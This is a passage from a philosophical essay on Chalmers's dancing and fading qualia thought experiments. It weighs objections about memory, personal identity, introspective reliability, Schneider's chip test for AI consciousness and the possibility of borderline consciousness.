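Surgeons now build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup, together with a switch. Both circuits receive signals from the rest of the brain, so their states keep in step, but only one at a time sends signals back. Chalmers is looking at an apple. After the operation he presumably still sees red, since the backup circuit doesn't affect the rest of his brain. Then someone flips the switch and the silicon circuit takes over. Apart from the idle neural circuit, which the surgeons could destroy, Chalmers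 is now the same sort of system as Bill. Bill sees blue, so Chalmers should see blue too. If someone flips the switch back and forth, the apple should look red, then blue, then red again. Chalmers calls this dancing qualia.

He would notice nothing. The two circuits do the same job, so the rest of his brain goes on exactly as it would have if nobody had touched the switch. He doesn't jump, exclaim or lose his train of thought, because any unusual reaction would mean that the circuits were not isomorphic. He also couldn't silently come to believe that his colours had flipped because, as with Searle's patient, no process in him could correspond to the new belief, unless his beliefs belong to a disembodied mind.

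A critic who thinks that inverted qualia are nomically possible must therefore accept that a rational person could stare at an apple while his experience of it changes from red to blue, and not be able to tell. Chalmers finds this entirely implausible, because he thinks that people can notice significant changes in their experience as long as they are rational and paying attention. In his book, he defends a similar but more general principle, that we usually have the capacity to notice our experiences. He allows exceptions for experiences that occur during sleep or pass too quickly, but neither applies if the switch stays in each position for several seconds. An unnoticed gap in consciousness would be easier to accept since, as Mogensen points out, nobody would be there to register it, whereas here the subject is conscious the whole time.

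The same argument works against absent qualia. Somewhere in the series of cases between a conscious person and Robot, there must be two neighbours whose experiences differ a lot in vividness. If a surgeon gives one of them the other's circuit as a backup and switches between the two, the patient's headache should go from throbbing to faint and back while he complains about it in the same tone of voice.

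Chalmers notes that someone could in principle perform the experiment, but he sees no point because he thinks we already know the result. He would report a constant shade of red, and would become even more convinced that functional organisation determines experience. He admits that this wouldn't be a proof, but thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. He seems to overrate this evidence. His report and his conviction would be exactly the same if his experience of colour had changed with each switch, so they can't support either hypothesis over the other. The experiment could only test whether the silicon circuit did the same job as the neurons.

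In *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides doubts that the switching would go unnoticed. If brain processes are partly random, two isomorphic circuits with the same inputs could drift into different states. Aides compares them to two slightly different videos produced by the same random program. Each looks normal on its own, but if you alternate frames from the two, a viewer may notice that something is wrong. This objection is fair if the surgeons leave both circuits running and switch between them at will, but they could avoid it by copying the active circuit's state into the backup at each switch. The backup would then do only what the original circuit could also have done.

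### The exceptions

Chalmers admits that the argument does not cover every pair of isomorphs, such as two that run at very different speeds. A circuit from a much faster system wouldn't work properly in a slower brain, so nobody could switch directly between the two. He would first slow the faster system down and then run the experiment. The change of speed might itself invert the colours, but he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could do this when nothing else could.

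The argument also can't rule out an effect of history, because no switch can give a person a different past. Chalmers imagines physically identical twins, one of whom sees green because he was born in the Southern Hemisphere, while the other sees red because he was born in the north. History can affect experience by changing the brain, but here a distant event would have to affect experience now without leaving any trace in the twins' bodies or surroundings. That sounds strange, although some philosophers have defended views with a similar consequence. In a note, Chalmers mentions Bogen and Lycan, who suggested that experience requires teleology, meaning roughly that the parts of the system have purposes. A system that fell into the right organisation by accident would then have no experience. Chalmers objects that this makes experience depend on the system's history. The switching argument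 has no bearing on the view, so it won't persuade someone who already holds it for other reasons to give it up.

The argument also fails to rule out very mild inversions, but for a different reason. Suppose one isomorph sees dark red and the other a slightly darker red, and the two shades are only nine just-noticeable steps apart. Each of the ten intervals could then cover nine-tenths of a step. Flipping the switch would make a difference too small for anyone to notice, so it would not be implausible that the subject fails to notice it.

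Switching more of the brain at once might reveal these cases, since fewer intervals mean bigger jumps. But replacing half the brain might create a new person, and nobody would expect a new person to notice that someone else had been seeing a different colour. Chalmers thinks that switching 20 or 25 per cent might still be safe. The table shows the drawbacks of each choice, again supposing that red and blue are 40 steps apart.

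| Share of the brain switched | Number of intervals | Largest jump from red to blue is at least | Inversions that could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 10 steps | under 4 steps |
| 20% | 5 | 8 steps | under 5 steps |
| 10% | 10 | 4 steps | under 10 steps |
| 5% | 20 | 2 steps | under 20 steps |
| 1% | 100 | 0.4 steps | under 100 steps |

At 1 per cent the argument no longer works even for red and blue, because a hundred unnoticeable changes could add up to the whole difference between them. With a smaller switch, we can be more certain that the same person is there before and after the flip, but less certain that his experience changes enough for him to notice.

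Chalmers has a good reply to this difficulty. Colour experience probably doesn't depend equally on every part of the brain. If it depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex, a single switch could replace that whole area and produce the entire inversion at once. Even an inversion of one or two steps would then be noticeable, and the person's identity would not be in doubt. He also argues that it would be arbitrary for the laws of nature to allow small inversions but not large ones, and that such slight differences between isomorphs would hardly matter. These two replies are weaker, because the first relies on a hunch that the laws are tidy, and in the second he gives up the claim that isomorphs have exactly the same experience.

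Finally, the subject might fail to notice a change at the edge of his visual field because he wasn't attending to it. A critic could therefore say that organisation determines only the colours we attend to. She would presumably have to say that an inverted colour at the edge flips back whenever someone turns his attention to it. Chalmers calls this position theoretically unsatisfying in the extreme, and it is hard to see why anyone would hold it except to escape the argument.

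### Whether experience is dancing already

Chalmers adds that if dancing qualia are possible, they might be happening to us all the time. The molecules in a neuron constantly move and change in their atomic makeup while the neuron keeps doing the same job. Evolution would tend to keep the job stable, because behaviour depends on it, but not the other details. If experience depends on those details, the colour you experience when you look at your apple may be changing from moment to moment. A critic who accepts dancing qualia in the case of the silicon circuit cannot dismiss this idea by saying that you would notice. Chalmers thinks there is no principled reason why replacing neurons with silicon should affect experience if changes within the neurons do not.

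This is a serious problem for the view that experience depends on the exact arrangement of molecules or on their quantum states, but less of one for a biological theory on which experience depends on a general kind of material. A neuron can exchange its molecules for others and still be a living cell with the same sort of chemistry, whereas a silicon chip was never a living cell. A critic who holds this view can say that our experience is stable because our brains continue to be made of the right kind of material, without appealing to what we would notice. But she has to say which features of neurons matter and why. The problem returns if she picks one that varies from hour to hour in a healthy brain, such as the concentration of some chemical, and says that it could vary without affecting how the neurons function.

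### A change of experience and an experience of change

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, accuse Chalmers of confusing two things. The experience before the flip differs from the experience after it, so there is a change of experience. It doesn't follow that anyone has an experience of change. If I see red and you see blue, our experiences differ, but neither of us experiences the difference.

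Van Heuveln and colleagues imagine a man called Bob, who has his own visual cortex, a silicon copy, and a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of his brain. CarboBob is the physical system made up of Bob's body, the rest of his brain and the original cortex. SiliBob has the silicon cortex instead. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob a blue one. Van Heuveln and colleagues ask whether the newly connected system experiences any change when the switch flips, and they argue that Chalmers gives no reason to think it does. They suspect that his language makes it seem obvious that there is a change. When he writes of colours dancing before an "inner eye", he suggests that the rest of the brain watches a picture sent by the visual cortex, when in fact the cortex is part of what does the seeing.

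They then argue that he would not notice a change. Any experience of change would have to correspond to some physical state of SiliBob. But his physical state after the flip is the same as if he had been connected all along, and in that case he would have noticed nothing. To illustrate this, they imagine that the flip destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly puts a silicon one in its place. The new brain might as well have had no predecessor, so there is no reason to expect its owner to notice that an earlier brain saw a different colour.

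*On Chalmers' "principle of organizational invariance"* (Greenberg 1998) accepts that the principle could be true but denies that the thought experiments support it. In a reply, Chalmers reports that Greenberg, too, objects that there are two systems and no single inner observer to see the colours change. Greenberg grants that Bob would feel and say that he was the same person, but argues that this is not enough.

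Chalmers agrees that the argument fails if the flip involves two subjects, so he keeps the switched region small. A person who had 75 per cent of his brain replaced with silicon might feel and claim to be the same person, and be wrong. But replacing a small part of the visual cortex seems unlikely to turn him into someone else, and Chalmers is willing to reduce the replaced share to 5 per cent or less. He also says that the argument requires only that one person's experiences change, not that Bob notices the change. Bob's failure to notice is what is supposed to be implausible.

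This answers the charge of equivocation. Van Heuveln and colleagues anticipate the answer and reply that we can reasonably count persons by their physical makeup, which would make CarboBob and SiliBob two different people. But if changing the material in a small part of the brain ended one person and began another, a patient who received a small brain implant would not survive the operation. Their example of replacing the whole brain doesn't support their view either, because Chalmers agrees that a change that large could produce a new subject.

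### What Bob remembers

van Heuveln and colleagues make a better objection when they turn to memory. To notice that the apple has changed colour, Bob has to compare how it looks now with how it looked a moment ago. They suggest that the brain doesn't store past experiences as if in a databank. It reconstructs them, using some of the same mechanisms that produced them in the first place. If so, SiliBob uses the silicon cortex both to see the apple and to remember it. He sees blue and remembers blue. After the next flip, CarboBob sees red and remembers red. Neither finds any mismatch.

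This objection is more damaging than the charge of equivocation, because it applies even if Bob is one person throughout. Van Heuveln and colleagues say they accept that it would be very implausible for Bob's colours to dance without his reporting it, but their account of memory gives a reason to find it less implausible. Our confidence that we would notice a big change comes from ordinary cases, such as watching a traffic light, in which the colour changes but our memory of the previous colour does not. Those cases are weak evidence of what would happen if the switch altered the colour and the memory together.

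The objection depends on where the brain reconstructs its memories of colour. Van Heuveln and colleagues say that psychological evidence supports their account, but they do not describe any. If the neurons outside the switched circuit were enough to give Bob a memory of red, he would remember red, see blue and still judge that nothing had changed, which would be as strange as Chalmers claims.

The philosopher Noa Latham argued that dancing qualia are logically impossible, because we can be certain that our experience hasn't changed radically in the very recent past. Chalmers replied that our memory could be wrong about this, just as we can't strictly rule out that the whole world is only a few minutes old. He claims only that such a change is extremely unlikely.

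The argument would not rely on memory if the switch were arranged differently. In Zuboff's story, the surgeon replaces only the tissue that handles the right side of the visual field. Suppose the switch does the same while Bob looks at an evenly painted red wall. If the colour he sees depends on the local tissue, the right half of the wall turns blue for him and the left half stays red. He has both experiences at once, so he can compare them without remembering anything. But he still judges that the wall looks the same all over, so he is wrong about an obvious difference within his present experience.

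A critic could avoid this result by saying that the colours depend on what the whole visual system is made of, so that the two halves always match. If she thinks that local tissue determines the colours, the problem arises even without a switch, because surgeons who replaced one side first would produce the same mismatched wall partway through the original series. Chalmers may therefore have conceded too much when he said that gradual replacement poses no problem for inverted qualia.

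### Why Chalmers changed his ranking

In 1995 and 1996, Chalmers thought the switching argument was more convincing than the fading argument, even against absent qualia. He wrote that an opponent might accept fading qualia, but that dancing qualia seemed "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" because the change is so sudden and striking. Mogensen cites a note that Chalmers published in 2010 for the opposite ranking, but doesn't give Chalmers's reason for it.

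The objections about memory and identity suggest one reason for preferring the fading argument. Joe is wrong about the experience he is having now. He says that his headache is throbbing when it is a twinge, and his mistake doesn't depend on remembering an earlier headache or on being the same person who had it. Bob, at least in the original version of the case, is wrong only when he compares his experiences at two times. At each moment he knows as much about his current colours as any other subject with inverted qualia. The switching argument therefore depends on assumptions about the comparison, including that one person has both experiences and that he can remember the first one accurately.

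The new ranking weakens the case for organisational invariance as a whole, because Chalmers relies on the switching argument to rule out inverted qualia. Someone convinced only by the fading argument could agree that Robot experiences the basketball game as vividly as Chalmers does, and still think it quite possible that Robot sees the red uniforms as blue.

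## Whether a rational subject could be wrong about all of its experience

Both of Chalmers's arguments assume that a conscious person who is rational and paying attention is broadly right about her own experience. Unless something like this is true, it isn't absurd for Joe to complain of a throbbing headache when he feels only a twinge, or for a man to stare at an apple without noticing that his experience of its colour is switching between red and blue.

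The assumption allows for ordinary mistakes, since Chalmers requires only that people be capable of judging their experiences reasonably. Someone who calls a dull ache sharp but corrects herself when she attends to it has this capability. Joe lacks it, because he could attend to his headache for a year, even with neurologists' help, and never find out that it was mild.

### Three readings of the premise

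One could argue that the premise is a conceptual truth because an experience its owner couldn't detect wouldn't be an experience. Kitcher (1995), in a commentary on Block's account of consciousness, comes close to this when she argues that phenomenal consciousness inevitably involves some sort of monitoring. But even if she is right, it doesn't follow that the monitoring is accurate, since a smoke alarm monitors a kitchen and can still go off when there is no smoke.

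In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block describes two people in pain, only one of whom is introspecting. He says both have conscious pains, simply because they are in pain. He also defends a view he calls phenomenal realism, which allows that we might know all the functional and cognitive facts and still be unable to find out which creatures are conscious. A phenomenal realist won't accept a definition that makes undetectable experience a contradiction.

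Chalmers doesn't rely on the conceptual reading either, since he grants that a subject like Joe is arguably coherent. That reading would also make his thought experiments largely unnecessary. If a headache throbs partly because the subject judges that it throbs, and functional organisation determines what she judges, then functional organisation already does much to determine how the headache feels.

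He presents the premise as an empirical claim, based on "every case with which we are familiar". These cases are all human beings, or at least animals with brains made of neurons, so they directly support only a regularity among creatures like us. That regularity holds fairly well. People who say they have throbbing headaches tend to hold their heads and struggle to concentrate, and people who claim to see many shades of red can usually sort them.

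However, nobody can directly compare another person's judgement with her experience. We can only observe that what other people say about their experience fits what they do, and we would observe the same fit in Joe. Each of us can also consult our own experience, but we do so by making more judgements about it. The regularity is therefore harder to test than, for example, the fact that people with fevers have high temperatures, though this is no reason to doubt that ordinary people know when they have headaches.

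Healthy people also disagree about how much they experience. Some say that their experience at any moment is full of detail, including the whole visual field, the hum of the fridge and the pressure of their shoes. Others say that they experience only the one or two things they are attending to. Unless people's experiences differ enormously, many intelligent people must be wrong about how much they experience. The mistake could come from checking. If you check whether you can feel your shoes, you will feel them, but checking may have created the feeling, much as opening a fridge door turns on the light.

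People also miss large changes in what they see. In some experiments, a person talking to a stranger fails to notice that someone else has taken the stranger's place during a brief interruption. Psychologists call this change blindness. It shows that we are worse at noticing changes than we suppose. But someone who knows where to look can see the difference at once, and Joe's mistake couldn't be corrected this way because nobody could tell him where to look. These cases give us reason to trust introspection less in general, but they don't show that it can fail as completely as it would in Joe.

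The replacement arguments require more than a regularity among humans. Joe's brain is half silicon, so the premise has to be a law that covers every conscious functional isomorph of a rational person, whatever its material. People are often right to extend regularities to new cases. If a trial of aspirin happened to include no left-handed people, they would still be given it, because nobody thinks that handedness affects how aspirin works. But a critic of organisational invariance does think that material affects experience.

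She can also explain why the regularity holds among humans and would fail in Joe. In a normal brain, she says, the same neurons produce the experience and send the signals that lead to judgements about it, whereas Joe's chips only send the signals. Similarly, the fuel gauge in a normal car is accurate because it responds to a float in the tank. If a mechanic replaced the float with a device that sent the signal of a full tank, the gauge would read "full" even when the tank was empty, and no number of observations of normal cars would count against this.

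The human evidence can't favour a law about all isomorphs over a law about neural brains, since both imply that ordinary people are broadly right about their experience. Chalmers can say that his law is simpler because it doesn't involve neurons. That is an advantage, but it won't persuade a critic who already thinks that the laws connecting matter with experience involve neurons, since she will expect the laws of self-knowledge to involve them too.

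### People who deny that they are blind

Some people who lose their sight insist that they can still see. This condition, called Anton syndrome, usually follows damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain. If these patients have no visual experience, then real people are sometimes as wrong about their vision as Joe is about his. Mogensen notes that the resemblance is especially close in the version where surgeons replace only Joe's visual neurons. Chalmers then has to explain why Joe's unnoticed blindness is much harder to accept than Anton syndrome.

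Chalmers replies that patients who deny their blindness are not fully rational. A person whose ability to form beliefs is impaired may believe anything, including that he is Napoleon or that the moon is pink. Joe, by contrast, talks sensibly, draws normal inferences and doesn't confabulate (invent answers without realising it).

This is a fair reply to anyone who offers Anton syndrome as a straightforward counterexample, because Chalmers restricted his premise to rational people. The patients may not even be wrong about their experience. A patient who vividly hallucinates the room around him is right that he is having a visual experience and wrong only in thinking that he sees the room. Chalmers says only that patients with Anton syndrome "likely" have no visual experiences.

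But the reply overestimates how well rationality protects against error. A patient with Anton syndrome seems irrational because he claims to see despite excellent evidence that he is blind, such as being unable to say how many fingers the doctor is holding up. Joe counts the fingers correctly, sorts the uniforms by shade and passes every eye test. He has no evidence that his vision has faded, so he would be irrational to believe it. Being rational means responding well to one's evidence, which prevents error only when the evidence is good. A perfectly rational woman who had spent her life in a flawless simulation would be wrong about almost everything around her.

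Chalmers therefore needs the further claim that a conscious person has a kind of evidence about her experience that can't mislead her so badly. Many people would find this plausible, since a headache seems present to the person who has it in a way that a table never is. But Joe's good sense in conversation doesn't show that he has the special access to experience that this claim describes.

People who deny that they are paralysed provide another reason for caution. A patient who can't move one side of his body may say that he has raised his arm when it has plainly stayed still, yet complain freely about other things that are wrong with him. These patients are not fully rational either, since they try to walk and fall over. Still, they show that a person can be wrong in one kind of judgement while his other judgements remain fairly good.

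### Experience without report

All these patients have brain damage, but a theory proposed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme implies that healthy people might have experiences they are unable to report. On this theory, as Mogensen describes it, a visual experience can arise from activity in limited regions at the back of the brain, without involving the rest. Lamme calls this activity recurrent because signals return from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. These signals need not reach the systems that a person uses to introspect or speak.

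The main alternative is the global workspace theory. *Theories of Consciousness* explains it by dividing the mind into suppliers and consumers of representations. Perceptual systems supply representations, such as one of a red shirt, and systems for reporting, reasoning, deciding and remembering use them. When the frontal cortex broadcasts a representation, all these systems can use it at once, and on this theory the broadcasting is the experience. No experience could then be cut off from the systems for report. If broadcasting by silicon counts too, it follows without a replacement argument that Joe's experience is as vivid as he says.

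Much of the dispute between these theories goes back to an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. He flashed a grid of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People could name only about four letters, although they often said they had seen more. In another version, a tone sounded just after the grid disappeared to indicate which row to report. People could then name about three of the four letters in whichever row was indicated, so they must have briefly retained information about most of the grid. Block concludes that they experienced more letters in detail than they could access.

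Schlicht (2012), in *Phenomenal consciousness, attention and accessibility*, argues that the evidence doesn't support Block's claim and can be interpreted without separating experience from access. This seems right about Sperling's experiment at least. People couldn't report all the letters, but they could have reported any of them if the right tone had sounded. The experiment shows that people can report only a limited amount, and it gives no example of an experience they couldn't access.

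Other experiments try to separate the brain activity that produces an experience from the activity involved in reporting it. If researchers show a face to one of your eyes and a house to the other, you will see the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again. An area of the visual cortex that specialises in faces becomes more active when you see the face, even though the two images never change. The frontal cortex may also become active, but if you are pressing a button to say what you see, that might only reflect the task. Several groups have therefore recently used methods that require no report, and activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, typically falls substantially when they do.

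This result helps Lamme's case, because it suggests that much of the frontal activity in earlier studies came from reporting. But the activity may not disappear entirely, and a person who isn't reporting what she sees might still be able to report it if asked. Researchers still disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex is necessary for experience.

In a different kind of experiment, people rate how clearly they see something. In 2011, Rahnev and colleagues showed people striped patterns and gave the unattended ones higher contrast, so that people could judge the orientation of attended and unattended patterns equally well. People still rated the unattended patterns as more visible. Some theorists infer that the experience of the unattended patterns was stronger. Block thinks that people may have felt more confident without seeing the patterns more vividly, in which case their ratings were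 a poor guide to their visual experience. The experiment can't settle this, because the ratings are its only measure of what the experience was like.

Even if Lamme and Block are right, Joe's mistake would be much worse than anything in these experiments. Sperling's subjects had detailed experiences that they failed to report, whereas Joe reports detailed experiences that he doesn't have. The ratings of the striped patterns were at most somewhat too high. Joe is also attending to the uniforms as closely as he can, and Chalmers's premise is only about people who are attending.

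But local theories remove one reason for believing Chalmers's premise. If experience arises in the visual cortex and judgements about it arise elsewhere, a person's judgements are accurate only because signals travel from one to the other. Something could interrupt or imitate these signals. Mogensen draws a similar conclusion, although he thinks a biological theorist who rejects local theories can keep the premise and resist the argument in another way.

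### Whether Joe has a pathology

Chalmers says that Joe suffers from "no functional pathology", so we can't explain his mistake as we explain those of a patient with Anton syndrome. In 2023, Block objected that Joe does have a pathology. In Mogensen's summary of the objection, Joe's introspective processes are misfiring completely. They should give him true beliefs about what his experience is like, but they lead him to believe that a faint pink is a bright red. If a person's eyes were this unreliable about the colours of things, we would readily say that something was wrong with the eyes.

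In his original paper, Chalmers answers that Joe's processes work as well as his own because the two of them are functionally isomorphic. Block replies that this begs the question by assuming that functional organisation alone determines whether someone's introspection is healthy. A person who thinks experience depends partly on material will deny this assumption, since she thinks two people can have the same organisation and differ in whether their introspection is accurate.

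The word "pathology" could mean two things. If it includes any failure to track one's own experience, Joe has a pathology, and the premise that healthy subjects are broadly right about their experience doesn't apply to him. If it means only a departure from normal causal organisation, Joe is healthy, but we need a reason to think that everyone who is healthy in this sense is right about their experience. Chalmers assumes his conclusion if that reason is that organisation determines experience.

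Chalmers could avoid the word "rational" and list the conditions that make people unreliable about their experience, such as distraction, exhaustion, self-deception and delusion. Joe has none of them. But we compiled that list by studying people with neural brains, and the dispute is about whether having silicon in the visual cortex belongs on it. Before anyone had described Anton syndrome, a doctor might have drawn up a sensible list that left it out.

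A non-circular definition of a healthy subject could not mention the accuracy of the subject's introspection or isomorphism with a normal person, and it would have to count Joe as healthy. We would also need an independent reason to think that subjects who meet the definition are broadly right about their experience even if their brains contain materials other than neurons. The first two conditions are easy to satisfy. One could define a healthy subject as someone who reasons consistently, remembers well and changes his mind in response to new evidence, and Joe does all of these things. But every known subject who meets this definition has a brain made of neurons, so the definition gives no new reason to extend the premise to Joe.

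Biology offers another possible definition. A heart is diseased when it can't do what hearts evolved to do, and perhaps introspection is diseased when it can't do what it evolved to do. But natural selection acts on introspection only through its effects on what people do, and Joe's has all the normal effects. This definition doesn't help Chalmers, whatever introspection evolved to do. If it evolved to help people act sensibly and explain themselves to others, Joe's works perfectly, and a healthy subject might still be wrong about his experience. If it evolved to represent experience correctly, Joe's fails, and he isn't healthy.

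A good theory of how people know their own experiences might limit how wrong anyone could be about them, for example by showing that every judgement about an experience has to contain that experience. It would have to show this for judgements in general, though, not just for those made by neural brains.

Block is right that Chalmers's appeal to pathology doesn't support the premise, but Block's objection doesn't make a subject like Joe any more likely. Mogensen thinks there is obviously something intuitively bizarre about Joe's case, and says he wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired the argument. Until someone does, a reader who finds Joe incredible is relying on that intuition and on what we know about human beings.

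### What the patient's report would be worth

In 2019, the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a way to test on yourself whether artificial components can support experience. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) describe the test in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*. Doctors temporarily suppress the activity in one region of your brain and have a silicon chip perform that region's function. You then introspect, and if the relevant kind of experience is still there, you conclude that the chip can support it.

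The test is for people who worry, as Searle and Block do, that a chip might produce the right behaviour without the experience, so it relies on what you find when you introspect as well as on how you behave. Schneider intends a pass to be good evidence that the chip supports experience, but a failure might only show that someone had wired a good chip badly.

Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the test has an "audience problem". People who already accept that a system which behaves in the right way is conscious don't need it. The people who need it are those who doubt that silicon can support experience, but they have no reason to trust the result. They worry that silicon could cause a system to claim experiences it doesn't have, and the patient's brain now contains silicon.

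The objection is easiest to see in terms of probabilities when the chip is an exact functional duplicate of the tissue it replaces. Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance that the chip supports experience and a 70 per cent chance that it doesn't. As in the switching experiment, the patient is certain to say that nothing has changed in either case. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the chip supports experience, given her report, is

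(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3.

Her answers give you no reason to be more or less confident than you were before the operation, because both hypotheses predict every answer equally well. Asking her more questions, or asking a thousand other patients, wouldn't change that.

The patient might protest that she isn't relying on what she says, because she can feel that her headache is still there. If the chip supports experience, she may well know that she has a headache. But if it doesn't, she will protest just as firmly. Her doctors can't tell from her protest whether the chip supports experience, and if Joe is possible, she can't tell either.

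A less exact chip could make the patient's report informative. Udell and Schwitzgebel say that Schneider's chips need only resemble the original tissue at a relatively high level of description, so the patient might notice something. Suppose she would report no change with 90 per cent probability if the chip supported experience, and with 60 per cent probability if it didn't. Her report of no change would then raise your confidence that the chip supports experience from 30 to about 39 per cent. But a sceptic can reject these numbers by arguing that the patient will notice a loss only when the chip sends the wrong signals, and that whether it sends the right signals has nothing to do with whether it produces experience. The two probabilities would then be equal, and the report would again provide no evidence about experience.

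Now suppose the operation fails, and the patient says that half of her visual field has gone dark. On either hypothesis, this can't happen if the chip is an exact duplicate, so we would learn that it isn't one. The surgeons might have connected it badly, or it might not do everything the neurons did. If they ruled out bad connections and the best chips kept failing, that would be evidence that silicon can't do what neurons do, but not that an isomorph can lack experience, because no patient in these trials would have been an isomorph of her former self.

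Unlike the chip test, Chalmers's own argument doesn't ask us to take Joe's word for anything, but the audience problem applies to it too. Anyone who believes in absent qualia already thinks that Robot's silicon can cause the judgement "my headache is throbbing" when there is no headache. She will expect the same chips to cause the same judgement in Joe when there is only a twinge.

Chalmers thinks the difference is that Joe is conscious and Robot isn't. But it is unclear how being conscious would help Joe discover his mistake. Suppose again that the surgeons have replaced only his visual areas. He can't learn from hearing the crowd whether he is experiencing red. The chips in his visual areas send the signals that normally accompany an experience of bright red, and the rest of his brain has no other information about his colour experience.

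The critic's position has an awkward consequence for her own self-knowledge. She is sure that her headache is throbbing, but she has to admit that she would be just as sure if part of her brain were silicon and she felt almost nothing. If she is a physicalist who identifies pain with a kind of neural activity, she can say that her pain causes her judgement, whereas in Joe's case the chips imitate pain's effects, so his error doesn't undermine her judgement. If she is a dualist who thinks that experience has no effect on the brain, she can't say this, because on her view pain causes neither her judgement nor Joe's.

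## Whether experience could stop suddenly or become indeterminate

A critic of organisational invariance can accept that rational people are broadly right about their experience, but question the assumption that somewhere between the conscious person and Robot, experience must either fade or stop at a single replacement. Experience may disappear in some other way, or a sudden stop may be less objectionable than Chalmers thinks.

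### Heaps

A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. But if you apply that rule 999,999 times, a single grain is a heap. Philosophers agree that this reasoning, called the sorites paradox, goes wrong, but they disagree about where. An argument that Robot must be conscious because replacing one neuron never ends a person's consciousness would have the same form and be no better.

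Chalmers denies that he is making a sorites argument. He says such an argument ignores the continuum between heaps and other piles, whereas he accepts that there could be a continuum in his case, and rejects the cases in the middle because Joe would be wrong about his own experience. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers doesn't assume that one replacement can never end consciousness. Chalmers seems to allow that it could, provided the experience was already very faint.

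The argument is not a sorites argument. But in the continuum Chalmers describes, the experience itself gets poorer, as bright red turns to pink. Heaps are different, because some piles are neither clearly heaps nor clearly not heaps, even though the sand itself doesn't fade. If experience can be indeterminate in this way, some systems in the series might be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, and none of them would have to see pink.

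### Ten places to draw the line

Mogensen starts from a biological theory on which having an experience is having a certain pattern of brain activity, much as being water is being H2O. As chips replace the neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is still a pattern of brain activity. He compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the metal with gold without changing the shape. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is a bronze of Aristotle, but it is definitely not a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, partway through the replacement of the neurons, it is indeterminate whether the subject has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience.

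Supervaluationism, one account of vagueness, makes this precise. On this account, a vague term can be given an exact boundary in many permissible ways. A sentence is true if it comes out true on all of these boundaries, false if it comes out true on none, and otherwise neither. On some versions, a sentence's degree of truth is the share of boundaries on which it comes out true.

Suppose the number in a system's name is the percentage of its neurons that have been replaced with silicon, so that X0 is the original person and X100 is Robot. Suppose also that there are exactly ten permissible places to draw the line around "brain activity". The last system with brain activity could then be any system from X45 to X54.

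| System | Boundaries on which it has the original experience | Degree of truth of "it has the experience" | Degree of truth of "it is the last to have it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| X44 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| X45 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| X46 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| X50 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| X54 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| X55 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

"It has the experience" becomes less true from X45 to X55, but no particular system is determinately the last to have it. With a hundred billion steps and ten billion permissible boundaries, the degree of truth would fall by only a ten-billionth at each step in the middle. Wherever the boundary is drawn, X50 either sees the uniforms in their full brightness or experiences nothing, so unlike Joe, it is never conscious and wrong about what it experiences.

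X50 will wrongly insist that it is definitely conscious. Mogensen doesn't find this worrying, because Robot makes a worse mistake, which Chalmers tolerates. Chalmers's generalisation about self-knowledge is also about conscious beings, and there are no uncontroversial cases of indeterminate consciousness to generalise from.

The answer is consistent, but it oddly implies that X50 is on the borderline between a throbbing headache and no feeling at all, with no fact about which it has. In most borderline cases, it matters little which way we decide, since a pile that is almost a heap is much like a small heap. But a throbbing headache is very different from no feeling at all. Someone who thinks a headache simply is brain activity may have to accept this consequence, because it is vague what counts as a brain.

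A property dualist can't as easily answer that experience becomes indeterminate. She thinks a law of nature connects matter with experience, and it would be strange for a basic law to refer to "brain activity" and leave open what happens when the brain is half silicon. If the law is exact, it determines what each system experiences, and Chalmers can ask again whether the experience fades or stops suddenly.

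### Whether experience has borderline cases

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, Searle and Michael Tye, have the intuition that consciousness is never indeterminate. Even a very slight tickle is still a tickle. If you try to imagine being halfway between having an experience and having none, you will probably imagine a dim blur, which is still an experience.

Mogensen says that explicit arguments for this view are rare. He cites one by Simon (2017), whose title mentions zombies, which are beings physically identical to us but without experience. Zombies can support the view as follows. If you know how many grains are in a borderline heap and how they are arranged, you can see why it is borderline. But if zombies are conceivable, you cannot tell from any physical description of X50 whether it has experience, so it is hard to see how you could tell from one that the case is borderline.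 A physicalist can answer that a description may fix a fact without revealing it. Someone who had never heard of chemistry could read that a glass contained H2O without realising that it contained water.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, defends the opposite view, that it can be indeterminate whether a creature has any experience at all. Mogensen cites him to support the claim that nearly every mainstream theory bases consciousness on something vague. For instance, if experience is information broadcast widely through the brain, there is no exact number of places the information has to reach. Mogensen also cites Hall (2023), who raises difficulties for the arguments against borderline cases.

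Evolution provides another reason to accept borderline cases of experience. Our ancestors changed gradually from single cells into human beings, and it is hard to believe that one of them had experiences while its parents had none. *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021) describes how well this gradual change fits the view that experience is what it feels like to be a system that senses, learns and acts. On this view, experience came into being gradually as these abilities developed. Anyone who rejects borderline cases seems forced to accept either a sharp boundary somewhere in this history or an extreme view, such as that everything has experience or that nothing does.

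Borderline cases of experience are hard to imagine, but this is only weak evidence against them. Imagining a state from the inside means imagining definitely being in it, so we would fail to imagine borderline states this way even if they were common.

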